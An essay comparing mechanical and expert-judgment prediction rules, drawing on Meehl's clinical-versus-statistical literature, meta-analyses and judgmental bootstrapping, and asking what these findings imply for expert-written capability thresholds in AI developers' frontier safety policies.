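# Data-derived actuarial rules and expert-written thresholds in AI safety policies

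## Two kinds of rule and the question about them

A decision rule is a fixed procedure for turning information about a case into a decision, such as whether to release a prisoner or admit a student. Social scientists have compared such rules with expert judgment since the 1920s, and the rules have usually done as well as the experts or better. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have also been writing rules, which describe the abilities that would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. An insurer bases its rules on counts of past deaths or accidents. The AI companies had almost no past cases of harms such as AI-assisted biological attacks to count, so their experts relied on their own judgment. It is unclear whether the older findings apply to rules made this way, which matters for how much anyone should trust the companies' rules.

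### Meehl's question

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, set the terms of the older debate in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He asked whether an expert who considers a set of facts about a student, a patient or a prisoner predicts the outcome better or worse than a formula using the same facts. Researchers score each prediction against what later happens.

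Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* excerpts one of the book's studies, in which the psychologist Theodore Sarbin compared two ways of predicting the grades of 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939. A clerk put each student's high-school rank and college aptitude test score into an equation derived from an earlier group of students. Counsellors, most of them with doctorates, had the same two numbers, along with an interviewer's notes, several more tests and an eight-page form the student had filled out, and they met each student before predicting. The clerk's predictions were at least as accurate as the counsellors'.

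Meehl drew two distinctions that people still blur. The first is between collecting information and combining it. A counsellor who interviews a student is collecting information, and a counsellor who decides what the interview and the test score together imply is combining it. The second is between two ways of combining information. In expert judgment, which Meehl's literature calls "clinical" or "holistic" prediction, an expert combines the facts in their head. A mechanical rule is a procedure that gives the same answer to anyone who applies it to the same facts. The comparison between them concerns only how information is combined.

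This second distinction does not depend on the kind of fact involved, as Grove and Meehl (1996) stress in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. A psychologist who forms an impression from a page of test scores is using judgment, even though the scores are numbers, while a parole board that scores life histories from a printed table is using a mechanical rule. A nurse's note that a patient seems "withdrawn" can also go into a formula, so experts can still supply observations when a mechanical rule takes over the final step of combining them.

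An institution that uses both methods, as people often suggest, still has to choose between them when they disagree. Grove and Meehl give the example of Jones, a dental school applicant. An equation predicts that Jones will do well, while the dean's committee, looking at the same facts, expects Jones to do badly. The school cannot both admit and reject Jones. Such disagreements are common, and the evidence leans towards formulas, which were about 10% more accurate on average in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues.

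### A rule fitted to past cases

Parole makes a good example of how a formula comes about. In Pennsylvania, as Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) describe in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, offenders with maximum terms of two years or longer come up for parole after half that time. Imagine a board with files on 1,000 people whom it released in earlier years. For each person the files record two cues, meaning pieces of information that might help to predict the outcome: the number of earlier convictions, and whether a job was waiting. They also record the outcome, a return to prison within two years. A clerk sorts the files into six groups and counts. (The numbers are invented.)

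| Earlier convictions | Job waiting | People released | Returned to prison | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| None | No | 150 | 30 | 20% |
| One or two | Yes | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| One or two | No | 150 | 60 | 40% |
| Three or more | Yes | 120 | 54 | 45% |
| Three or more | No | 180 | 117 | 65% |

The rate across all 1,000 people is about 33%. This is the base rate, or how often the outcome occurs among all cases. For a new applicant, the clerk finds the right row and reads off the last column.

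The board still needs a cut-off, the value at which its decision changes. If it had refused parole wherever the rate was 40% or higher, it would have kept 450 people from the old files in prison, of whom 231 returned after release and 219 did not. A 50% cut-off would have kept only 180 people in prison, but 214 of the 820 released would have returned. The table shows the errors each cut-off would produce, and the board has to decide which errors it would rather make.

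This is an actuarial rule, or fitted rule, which is a mechanical rule whose weights or cut-off somebody estimated from cases with known outcomes. Now suppose the board has no files. Its members talk over their experience and write a rule to refuse anyone with three or more earlier convictions, and anyone with one or two who has no job to go to. This refuses the same 450 people. It is a written rule, meaning one whose contents experts choose without estimating them from outcomes, but a clerk with only the finished instructions could not tell it from the fitted one. The members don't know that 219 of the 450 would have stayed out of trouble. They could just as easily have written a rule about age or hometown, and nothing in the procedure would have warned them that it was a poor one.

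### Safety policies and capability thresholds

AI companies are like the board without files. A developer's safety policy, also called a frontier safety framework, sets out how the company will test its most advanced models for severe dangers and what it will do about them. Most of these policies focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the field.

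Most policies rely mainly on capability thresholds, which describe a level of AI ability that calls for stronger safeguards. They take the form "if a model can do X, then we apply safeguards Y". In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one X is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. The safeguards include automated filters on the model's use, access controls, and security measures. Companies run tests called evaluations to find out whether a model can do X. They often want to measure uplift, which is how much the model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with working without it.

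METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and the first version of Anthropic's took effect that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies agreed to publish policies, and four more have joined since. In December 2025 METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted only twelve companies with published policies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The number had more than doubled during that year, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a survey from August 2026, still gives it as twelve. By METR's tally, nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds, and those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA do not.

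The policies began as voluntary documents, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also commit to defining measurable risk tiers based on what models can do.

Meanwhile, AI companies have loosened the "then" half of the formula. Anthropic now lists its own plans separately from the safeguards it recommends to the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the industry list unilaterally. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development near specified danger thresholds (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even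 as capabilities grow*, 2026).

Companies could base their thresholds on something other than capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from an industry association, compares the main options. A compute threshold limits the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Compute is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger, since developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less of it. A risk threshold limits the estimated probability and size of the harm. Aviation regulators use such limits, drawing on empirical data and well-understood kinds of failure, but according to the brief, AI lacks historical data and may fail in unprecedented ways. Capability thresholds are a compromise, since capabilities are more closely related to harm than compute is and easier to assess than risk.

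### Where a rule comes from and how people apply it

Debates about safety policies often conflate how a rule was made with how people apply it. A rule can be fitted to outcome data or written by experts, and people can apply either kind mechanically or by judgment.

People may still use judgment to adjust the predictions of a fitted rule. Melton, in another of the studies that Meehl reviewed, had counsellors forecast the grades of 543 freshmen. Counsellors who knew the equation's prediction tended to do slightly worse than the equation alone, though the difference was only borderline significant. Conversely, applying a written rule may require no judgment. The EU's AI Act, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. That threshold was not fitted to a record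 of disasters, but applying it requires only the training figures.

| | Applied mechanically | Applied by judgment |
|---|---|---|
| **Fitted to outcomes** | A clerk enters two scores in Sarbin's equation and reports the grade | A counsellor sees an equation's forecast and then makes his or her own |
| **Written by experts** | A model's training compute is above or below the EU's line of 10²⁵ operations | A company's staff decide whether test results show that a model could "significantly help" a novice make a weapon |

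Most capability thresholds belong in the bottom right-hand cell, though some fit it better than others. METR observes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, which puts their thresholds closer to the mechanical column. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds, arguing that they allow flexibility while understanding of the risks is still developing. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

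Meehl's side of the argument covered more than fitted formulas. Grove and Meehl count as mechanical any scheme that gives precisely reproducible predictions, whether or not it is statistically optimal, including unweighted sums and even a single measure with an arbitrary cut-off. The earliest comparison they know of, published by the sociologist Ernest Burgess in 1928, used a rule of this sort. Burgess took 21 facts about each of 3,000 Illinois parolees and, by their account, counted those that expert opinion considered favourable or unfavourable. In 1941 Wittman used a 30-item scale to predict how schizophrenic patients would respond to electroshock, and set the weights by judging how much importance earlier studies had given to each item. Meehl noted that of the fifteen studies in his 1954 book that combined several variables, only seven had efficiently estimated weights. In the other eight,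 researchers set the weights by judgment or another suboptimal method.

But by the same definition, an AI threshold is not a mechanical rule if two careful readers could apply it to the same test results and reach different verdicts, however formal the document around it. In Meehl's terms, a company using such a threshold would still be relying on expert judgment, with the written standard as one of the things its experts consider.

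### The parts of a rule

A rule has five parts, and it can be sound in one and poor in another. The first is the choice of what to measure. The parole board chose convictions and a job, and might have chosen age. The second is how the cues combine, which the board did by sorting people into groups and Burgess did by counting points. The third is the cut-off, which for the board was a return rate of 40% and for Anthropic is the word "significantly". The fourth is applying the rule to each new case. This is harder than it sounds, because someone has to decide, for example, whether a cousin's promise of work counts as a job, or whether a high score on a biology test counts as help to a would-be weapon maker. The fifth is the check against outcomes, which the board can make after two years by counting who came back.

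Grove and Meehl gathered studies that compared experts with formulas. The experts had either the same facts as the formula or more, and the researchers scored both against what later happened. These studies are strong evidence about how to combine cues, but much weaker evidence about whether a group of experts can pick the right things to measure when no later outcome will show if they were right.

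### Two answers

There is a reasonable argument that the findings carry over, and that rules beat judgment even when experts write them. Grove and Meehl suggested that a clinic without a formula build one from its staff's opinions by the Delphi method, in which experts revise their views in light of one another's. A formal procedure based on those pooled judgments, they wrote, "will almost certainly do as well as they are doing and probably somewhat better." On this view, a company should write down in advance what would alarm it and keep to that, because otherwise the same experts would decide afresh each time, with a product waiting for release. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns that decisions without predefined thresholds may become more ad hoc.

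The opposing answer is that a written threshold preserves the errors in the expert judgment behind it. If the experts picked the wrong ability to watch, the rule repeats that mistake for every model. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) find that companies have produced their thresholds "in an ad hoc manner, with limited justification", and that the thresholds differ in scope, specificity and even the categories of risk they cover. Since the companies are worried about much the same dangers, at least some of those choices are probably mistaken. Burgess and Wittman also wrote their own rules, but other people could then score them against parole records and recovered patients, which is the only reason anyone knows they worked.

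Much of the disagreement is about what the experts knew when they wrote the rules. A clinic's staff have watched some of their patients recover and others not, so their pooled opinion contains a good deal of outcome data, though badly remembered. Specialists in biological weapons know a lot about how such weapons work but have almost no experience of how often an AI model's help is decisive. An optimist can fairly answer that these specialists would be no better informed if they judged each model without a rule, but this reply assumes that companies apply their rules mechanically. If staff must interpret "significantly" for each new model, a company may get the fixed errors of a written rule without the consistency that made Burgess's tally useful.

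## What comparisons of experts and formulas found

By 1954 Meehl had found about 20 studies that compared how well experts and a formula made the same kind of prediction. He counted one as a win for the experts, but an error had inflated its test statistics. Grove and Meehl would score it as a tie, which leaves no study in the set where the experts predicted better.

The book alarmed many clinicians and prompted a wave of new comparisons. Many of the researchers who ran them, including Meehl, hoped the results would favour clinical judgment, but they rarely did.

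### One comparison in detail

Wittman's 1941 study of electroshock treatment compared two predictions of how well each schizophrenic patient would do. The psychiatric staff made one when they discussed the patient at a diagnostic conference before treatment began. The other came from Wittman's 30-item scale, which staff filled in from the patient's social history and psychiatric examination. The items, none of which was a test score, ranged from nearly factual ones, such as how long the psychosis had lasted, to heavily interpretive ones, such as whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" or an "oral-erotic" character.

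After treatment ended, the therapy staff met and placed each of the 343 patients in one of five categories. For each category, the table gives the percentage of patients whose outcome the scale predicted correctly and the percentage whose outcome the psychiatrists predicted correctly. Grove and Meehl read the percentages off a graph in Wittman's paper.

| Outcome | Psychiatrists correct | Scale correct | Patients |
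|---|---|---|---|
| Unimproved | 49% | 85% | 139 |
| Slightly improved | 34% | 46% | 31 |
| Improved | 36% | 75% | 51 |
| Much improved | 41% | 86% | 66 |
| Remission | 52% | 90% | 56 |

Across all the patients, the scale was right about 81% of the time and the psychiatrists about 45%. Predicting "unimproved" for every patient would have been right 41% of the time, so the psychiatrists' discussions added very little accuracy. The true gap was probably wider. Grove and Meehl suspect that the original forecasts influenced the staff's final ratings, which would have made the psychiatrists look more accurate than they were.

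The results also depend on whether a formula is tested on new cases. An equation fitted to one group of patients picks up some chance patterns in that group, so it will predict more accurately for those patients than for later ones. Wittman avoided this problem by taking the scale's weights from earlier studies, so every patient was a new case. Sarbin avoided it by fitting an equation to one class of students and using it to predict the grades of a later class.

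Sarbin found a much smaller gap between formula and experts than Wittman did. Researchers usually express validity, or how well predictions track the outcome, as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For the 89 women, the equation's predictions correlated .70 with grades and the counsellors' .69, effectively a tie. For the 73 men, the correlations were .45 for the equation and .35 for the counsellors.

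### The large reviews

In 1996 Grove and Meehl summarised a meta-analysis, a study that puts the results of many others on a common scale and pools them. Grove and colleagues published it in full in 2000. They had looked for every study in English since the 1920s that compared human and mechanical predictions of health or behaviour, and found 136, containing 617 separate comparisons. The predicted outcomes included cancer recovery, business failures, parole violations, survival in air crew training and football results.

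The team excluded studies in which the expert and the formula predicted for different people, since one of them might have had easier cases. They also excluded studies in which the experts could skip hard cases but the formula could not. For each remaining study, they took the median difference in accuracy between the two methods and called it decisive only if it was about as large as the gap between being right 50% and 60% of the time, or roughly the gap between correlations of .50 and .57.

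By this standard, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were ties and 8 favoured the experts. The team had hoped to find fields where experts do better, but the eight exceptions had no field, profession or other obvious feature in common. Grove and Meehl attributed these exceptions to chance and to the extra information that experts often had.

The next large review appeared in 2006 and covered 67 studies from 56 years of research on predictions by mental health practitioners. It yielded 92 effect sizes, or standardised differences between the two methods. Statistical methods were again somewhat more accurate. In the 48 comparisons that met the strictest standards, the gain was 13%, close to the 10% average that Grove and colleagues found. *Meehl's contribution to clinical versus statistical prediction*, published the same year, judged that Meehl's conclusion had stood up "extremely well for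 half a century".

In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues compared experts with formulas in hiring and university admissions, using 25 samples from 17 studies. They matched the information available to the expert and the formula as closely as they could, and never gave the formula more. To account for how each fitted equation would perform on new cases, they estimated its validity in two ways. The more generous estimate assumes that an organisation keeps refining the weights as data come in, while the stricter one assumes that it reuses the original weights on the next batch of people.

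| Outcome | Experts | Formula, weights refined | Formula, weights reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .28 | .44 | .40 |
| Advancement at work | .36 | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in job training | .16 | .31 | .31 |
| College or graduate grades | .48 | .58 | .56 |
| Other academic results | .46 | .47 | .46 |

For job performance, the formula's validity was more than 50% higher than the experts' on the generous estimate and over 40% higher on the strict one. Kuncel and colleagues calculate that if a firm hires three applicants in ten and its managers combine test and interview results in their heads, it loses about a quarter of the improvement in hiring that those results could have given it. On the strict estimate, though, the formula did no better than the experts for two of the five outcomes, and it did worse for none.

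A team of forensic psychologists recently pooled 31 studies, with 45,673 risk judgments, using methods it had registered in advance. Total scores on risk assessment tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending better than unstructured judgment did. This held across populations and settings.

### Why the expert share keeps changing

Accounts of this literature give different figures for how often experts outperform formulas, although they all describe the same set of studies. Meehl's 1996 preface, which Pollock quotes, put the figure at "not more than 5 percent" of 136 studies, but experts did better in eight of them, which is 5.9%. Grove and colleagues gave a range of 6 to 16%, and said that formulas were substantially better in 33 to 47% of studies. Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment*, an overview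 of violence risk assessment, uses the lower end, describing formulas as dramatically better in about a third of comparisons.

The 1996 tally of 64, 64 and 8 is at the end of both ranges that most favours formulas. Other analyses of the same studies classified some of them differently. This is easy to do because the line between a win and a tie is a choice, which Grove and Meehl admit they made "somewhat arbitrarily". Reviewers of the earlier literature had used statistical significance as the line and found that about three-fifths of studies favoured the formula and two-fifths were ties.

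A reviewer also has to decide how to count a study with many comparisons. In 1965 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg tested a very large number of formulas against novice and expert judges on one diagnostic task, so counting comparisons instead of studies gives that task a lot of influence. Grove and Meehl found that almost all the apparent advantage of formulas that let one cue change the effect of another came from Goldberg's study.

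The result depends most on how one counts ties. Grove and Meehl think it fair to credit a tie to the formula, because formulas are usually cheaper. Meehl calculated that a case conference at a Veterans Administration hospital cost at least twelve times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. Crediting ties this way puts formulas ahead in 94% of the studies. On accuracy alone, experts did at least as well as the formula in 53% of them. The second figure may be more useful to a company that would consult its experts anyway.

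### Objections to the evidence

Grove and Meehl found that neither experience nor years of professional training made much difference to how judges compared with the formula. The judges ranged from people with no relevant experience to highly trained medical specialists, so this is evidence against critics' claim that the studies used weak experts. The experts in the hiring studies knew the jobs and organisations they were predicting for. In four of the 25 hiring samples they judged as a group, and the formula did better in all four.

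Clinicians often reply that a formula may outperform the average expert but would not outperform them. Grove and Meehl answer that a clinician who believes this should produce a track record, and few have one.

The evidence is mixed on whether better feedback would have made the experts more accurate. Where feedback helps, it tends to bring weaker judges up to the level of better ones without making the better ones more accurate than formulas. Goldberg's judges learned immediately whether each of their 861 diagnoses was right, and still did not come close to a simple formula that gave equal weight to four test scores.

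In most of the 136 studies, the experts had all the information the formula had and more, and no study gave the formula more than the experts. Sarbin's counsellors even interviewed their students. This counts against a second complaint, that researchers denied the experts information they would normally have. The amount of information may still matter, and the 2006 review found that it affected the size of the gap. But any bias in the design of these studies favoured the experts.

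Study quality is a more serious worry. An umbrella review examined nine systematic reviews of violence and reoffending, all of which concluded that structured risk judgments were better than unstructured ones. However, the 46 underlying studies of unstructured judgment had enough limitations to leave the strength of that conclusion in doubt. The later meta-analysis of 31 studies partly addresses this worry, since the tools still did better after the researchers allowed for the risk of bias.

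Kuncel and colleagues note that they had few studies and that publication bias could be distorting their results. They also could not correct for errors in the outcome measures, such as a supervisor's careless rating, or for firms observing the performance only of people they hire. These last two problems lower the correlations for both experts and formulas, so the true gap between them is probably larger than the measured one.

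The evidence from medicine is the least favorable to formulas. A systematic review compared doctors' diagnoses with clinical prediction rules, which estimate from past cases whether a patient has a disease. In the few studies available, the rules were rarely better. A method that cleared more patients of disease generally missed more cases as well. The reviewers thought the doctors and the rules differed mostly in their thresholds for diagnosing disease. Comparing hit rates can therefore make a formula look better or worse than an expert only because the two use different thresholds. Correlations are less vulnerable to this problem because they use the whole range of predictions.

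The best-known objection to formulas is that they leave out rare facts. Meehl imagined an equation that gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday. A researcher who then learns that the professor has just broken a leg and is in a hip cast should obviously ignore the equation. Clinicians often feel that many of their own cases involve similar facts.

Grove and Meehl reply that where the expert agrees with the formula, the two are right equally often. If experts were right more often than not when they overrode it, they would therefore have the better overall record. They don't, so their overrides must do harm on the whole. The broken leg is also a special case, because it is easy to see and its effect on a person's plans is well known. A clinician who overrides a formula because a patient seems unusually motivated can't observe the motivation as reliably or be as sure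 of its effect.

Grove and Meehl conceded that the argument does not show that all overrides are bad. An expert may disagree with a formula because of a special fact, or because they weighed the ordinary facts badly. The second kind is probably much more common and could hide a useful minority of the first. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two, and they recommended that experts override a formula only when the evidence is very clear.

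Dawes and colleagues also give a reason not to be too impressed by formulas. In the Pennsylvania parole data, the best of the interviewers' ratings correlated only .06 with what happened to parolees in the following year. A three-variable model's predictions correlated .22, which was clearly better but still left about 95% of the variation in outcomes unexplained.

### How many of the rules nobody fitted

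Many of the formulas in these reviews used weights that were not estimated from data. They include the judgment-weighted scales in Meehl's book and the rules in eight of the 25 samples that Kuncel and colleagues reviewed. The rules in those eight samples used unit weights, which means they added or averaged standardised scores, counting each one equally. In all eight, the rule predicted better than the experts did, and the average correlation was about .33 for the rules and .23 for the experts.

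These eight samples also explain part of the earlier table. The formula's figure for job training is .31 on either estimate because both samples used unit weights, so there were no fitted weights that could do worse on new people. The estimate for advancement at work falls from .50 before any correction to .36 because it depends mostly on regressions with many predictors and small samples.

Grove and Meehl do not say how many of the 136 studies used formulas without weights estimated from data, though their broad definition of a mechanical rule included such formulas. They report that weighted equations did best and that unweighted sums did not seem to work as well. Weights estimated from data evidently help somewhat, but formulas without them have often beaten the experts.

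The rules in these comparisons generally drew on earlier evidence about outcomes. A hiring battery with unit weights typically contains ability tests and work simulations that employers have used for decades, and earlier studies had checked many of them against job performance. Sarbin chose high-school rank and an aptitude test because researchers already knew that both predicted grades. The nearest thing to a rule based on expert opinion alone is Burgess's tally of 21 factors for parole. It was markedly better than three prison psychiatrists at predicting who would fail on parole, but slightly worse at predicting who would succeed. The psychiatrists also left a sizable share of the cases undecided, while the tally produced a prediction for every one.

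### What the studies have in common

Each of these comparisons needed a set of similar cases. Burgess had 3,000 parolees, and even the smallest samples in the hiring and admissions review had a few dozen people. The researchers could also learn the outcomes within a reasonable time. Sarbin had the students' grades, Wittman's colleagues rated patients when the treatment ended, and the Pennsylvania researchers waited a year. Someone also recorded the cues in much the same way for each person, using the same aptitude test or list of 30 items.

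The number of cases matters for fitted rules, as the fall from .50 to .36 shows. It matters much less for a rule with equal weights, although researchers still need plenty of cases to test whether such a rule works.

There is less evidence on how similar new cases must be to those used to build a formula. Clinicians have long objected that a formula from one clinic may fail in another. Grove and Meehl think it would lose some accuracy but would probably keep some of its lead over clinicians. They knew of no evidence against this view but offer no systematic test of it. They suggest weighting the predictors equally where two groups of patients differ a lot. They also knew of no general finding on how quickly formulas go out of date.

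Kuncel and colleagues are more confident that formulas hold up over time. They point out that the main dimensions of a manager's job have changed little since the 1950s, and that a formula with somewhat wrong weights still predicts well unless a cue that used to be a good sign becomes a bad one. They say nobody has observed such a reversal in the hiring literature. This is reassuring for predictions about managers, but less so for fields where the thing being predicted changes from one year to the next.

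The result has held across cues of widely varying quality. The cues in the 136 studies ranged from sophisticated medical tests to crude tallies of life history. Wittman's scale did very well with impressions that few psychiatrists today would defend, though it used the same fixed list of them for every patient. None of the large reviews compared the same rule on carefully and carelessly recorded cues, so it is hard to know how much of the formulas' success depended on using a fixed list.

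The 2006 review found that the size of the formulas' advantage varied with other features, including the type of prediction, the type of formula and the setting in which people gathered the data. Experts did not reliably outperform the formulas in any field or at any level of seniority.

No review compared predictions whose outcomes could be observed with predictions whose outcomes could not. Grove and colleagues accepted a study only if it reported how the predictions had turned out, and Kuncel and colleagues required a correlation with a measured result. The reviews also did not sort their studies by how long the outcome took to occur, so they do not estimate whether the formulas' lead grows or shrinks when the outcome takes ten years instead of one.

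## Why a rule can beat its author without outcome data

An organisation with no record of outcomes cannot fit a rule to them, but it can fit one to its experts' judgments. In the 1960s several psychologists suspected that a formula built only from an expert's judgments could predict outcomes better than the expert, and in most tests since then it has. This is the strongest argument for written thresholds, because it doesn't require data on past disasters.

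### Copying the expert

Imagine an experienced psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who estimates from a phone call how likely each caller is to attempt suicide, but only occasionally learns what became of a caller. Suppose the estimates correlate .40 with what happens. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, uses this example to argue that the estimates can be improved without following up the callers, because people are inconsistent. A tired or distracted psychologist will give different estimates for the same facts on different days. Those differences have nothing to do with the caller, so they can only make the estimates less accurate. Removing them would improve the estimates even if no one knew which ones had been wrong.

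A researcher can build a rule from an expert's judgments by asking the expert to judge many cases, all described by the same numerical cues. The researcher then uses regression to find the cue weights that best reproduce those judgments. The resulting linear formula multiplies each cue by its weight and adds up the results. Psychologists call this formula a model of the judge, and they call replacing the judge with it "bootstrapping". The formula is a mechanical rule but not an actuarial one, because its weights come from the expert's judgments and not from outcomes.

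Goldberg tried this with 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics, all diagnosed as either psychotic or neurotic. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic, using only the patient's 11 scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Linear models of their ratings matched the diagnoses better than the psychologists did in 25 of the 29 cases, even though clinicians believed that the pattern among the scores mattered more than the separate scores, which should have favored the psychologists. The typical model's validity was .31 and the typical psychologist's was .28. No psychologist's validity exceeded that of his or her model by more than .01.

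The gain was small, but it held up on new cases. When Goldberg built each model from only 86 patients and tested it on the other 775, 72% of the models still did better than their psychologists.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes reviewed other studies of this kind in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). In one, 80 graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted the first-year grades of 90 others, and each student's model did better than the student. Dawes knew of one published exception, in which 43 bank loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right 74% of the time and their models 72%. But the financial ratios they used had very lopsided distributions, and when Goldberg rescaled the ratios and rebuilt the models, 72% of the models did better than their officers.

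Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, adds three studies in which models of managers improved companies' production decisions. He also notes that the models' predictions are usually similar to the experts' own, as one would expect if the gains are small.

### The lens model equation

It is possible to work out when a model of the judge will do better than the judge. The method comes from the lens model, a framework devised by the psychologist Egon Brunswik, in which both the judgment and the outcome depend on the same set of cues. A researcher runs two regressions on those cues, one to reproduce the judgments and one to predict the outcomes. The judge's validity, r, is then

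r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

- **Re** is how well the best linear formula predicts the outcome from these cues. It measures how predictable the world is, given this information.
- **Rs** is how well a linear formula reproduces the judge's own judgments. Researchers treat it as the judge's consistency, although a judge who faithfully followed some complicated rule would also score low.
- **G** is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It is high if the judge weights the cues in roughly the way the outcome does.
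- **C** is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is above zero if the judge knows something useful that the linear formula misses, such as a fact that is not on the list or a combination of cues that has a special meaning.

The equation follows from splitting each judgment and each outcome into the part its regression formula reproduces and a remainder. The remainders are uncorrelated with the cues, so the judge's formula part can correlate only with the outcome's formula part, and the judge's remainder only with the outcome's remainder. When judgments and outcomes are standardized, the formula parts have standard deviations of Rs and Re, and the remainders have standard deviations of √(1 − Rs²) and √(1 − Re²). Multiplying the formula parts' standard deviations by their correlation, G, and the remainders' by theirs, C, gives the equation's two terms.

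When the model replaces the judge, Rs becomes 1 because a formula reproduces its own predictions perfectly. The second term disappears and the first becomes G·Re. The model therefore gains G·Re·(1 − Rs) from its consistency and loses the C term.

Suppose C is zero, so replacing the judge with the rule loses no extra knowledge. With Re at 0.7 and Rs at 0.75, the results depend on G as follows.

| Match between the judge's weights and the best ones (G) | Judge's validity | Validity of the judge's model |
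|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| −0.2 | −0.105 | −0.14 |

The model's validity is a third larger than the judge's in every row, whether the judge is good or bad. A judge with a G of −0.2 gets things slightly backwards, perhaps because they mistake a reassuring sign for an alarming one. The judge's lapses dilute this mistake, but the model repeats it every time and so does worse. A model of a judge with a G of 0.3 has only half the validity of an inconsistent judge with a G of 0.8. It would usually be better to find someone who understands the problem than to make someone who doesn't more consistent.

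At three of the seven hospitals and clinics in Goldberg's study, the least accurate model had a slightly negative correlation with the diagnoses.

### How much experts know that the formula misses

With a G of 0.8 in the example above, the judge would match the model only if C reached about 0.30. With a G of 0.3, a C of 0.11 would be enough. Codifying expert judgment is therefore riskier when the experts' general policy is poor, because their usefulness may come from the part of their judgment that the formula leaves out.

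At one site in Goldberg's study, the psychologists outperformed their models, with a validity of .20 against .13. Their average G was only .24, and their C was .19. Across all the patients, G averaged .68, Re .46, Rs .77 and C .08, which makes the first term of the equation about .24 and the second about .05. Switching to models would remove the second term and raise the first to .31.

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected the same statistics for 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers. On average, Re was .79, Rs .80, G .81 and C .05. The judges' average validity was .55, and their models' was .64. The models had higher average validity in every task category the researchers examined. The published version (2008), which has the same title, uses a slightly different set of 249 tasks from 86 papers.

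These averages come mostly from laboratory tasks, and many of the judges were novices. Karelaia and Hogarth report separate figures for experts, whose average G was .68, Rs .83, Re .74 and C .17. With those numbers, the equation puts the models ahead of the experts by only about .02, compared with about .13 over novices. This comparison is rough, because multiplying averages gives only an approximate result and the experts also had less predictable tasks. But it suggests that a model's advantage over people who know the subject is much smaller. Karelaia and Hogarth found the same pattern when they allowed for other differences between tasks. The models' lead was also larger when judges could not learn from the task, and when researchers gave them the cues instead of having them find the cues themselves.

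An AI company's specialists are experienced and have to work out for themselves which test results matter, both of which should reduce the benefit of codifying their judgment. But they have had little chance to learn how their judgments about dangerous models turn out, which should increase the benefit.

Camerer (1981) was more optimistic in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*. Camerer combined the equation with data from many studies and concluded that models of judges improve predictions "slightly under almost any realistic task conditions", so people can use them "blindly" where outcome data are missing or vague. This is reasonable if the experts' policy is at least somewhat valid, but that is hard to check without outcomes.

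### What codifying removes and what it keeps

Codifying an expert's policy removes only the inconsistency in how the expert applies it. The rule keeps the expert's choice of cues and their weights. If the expert never thought to ask whether a caller owned a gun, the formula will leave out gun ownership for every caller.

Consulting more experts solves only part of this problem. Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists for each patient, and the average had a validity of .35, better than the typical psychologist or the typical model. A model of the average did no better, with a validity of .33. Averaging mostly cancelled out the psychologists' random lapses, raising Rs from .77 for the typical psychologist to .89. It did little to correct the weights, presumably because the psychologists had learned much the same things about the questionnaire, and G rose only from .68 to .72.

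Goldberg quotes a 1965 book by Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, which warns that if judges have "common misconceptions" about some piece of information, a formula that copies them will weight it improperly too. Suppose a company asks 20 biologists to help write a threshold, and all 20 believe that the hardest step in making a weapon is obtaining the pathogen. If the hardest step is actually growing it in quantity, the rule will target the wrong kind of help, and the biologists' agreement will make it look well founded.

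The most accurate of Goldberg's models of individual psychologists had a validity of .43, close to the .46 of the best linear formula he could fit to the diagnoses. Copying the best expert could therefore work almost as well as fitting a formula to outcomes, but he could not find a reliable way to identify that expert without using the diagnoses. The most consistent psychologists were no more accurate than the others. Those who agreed most with the group had models about as good as the group's average, while those who disagreed with it had models that were either much better or much worse.

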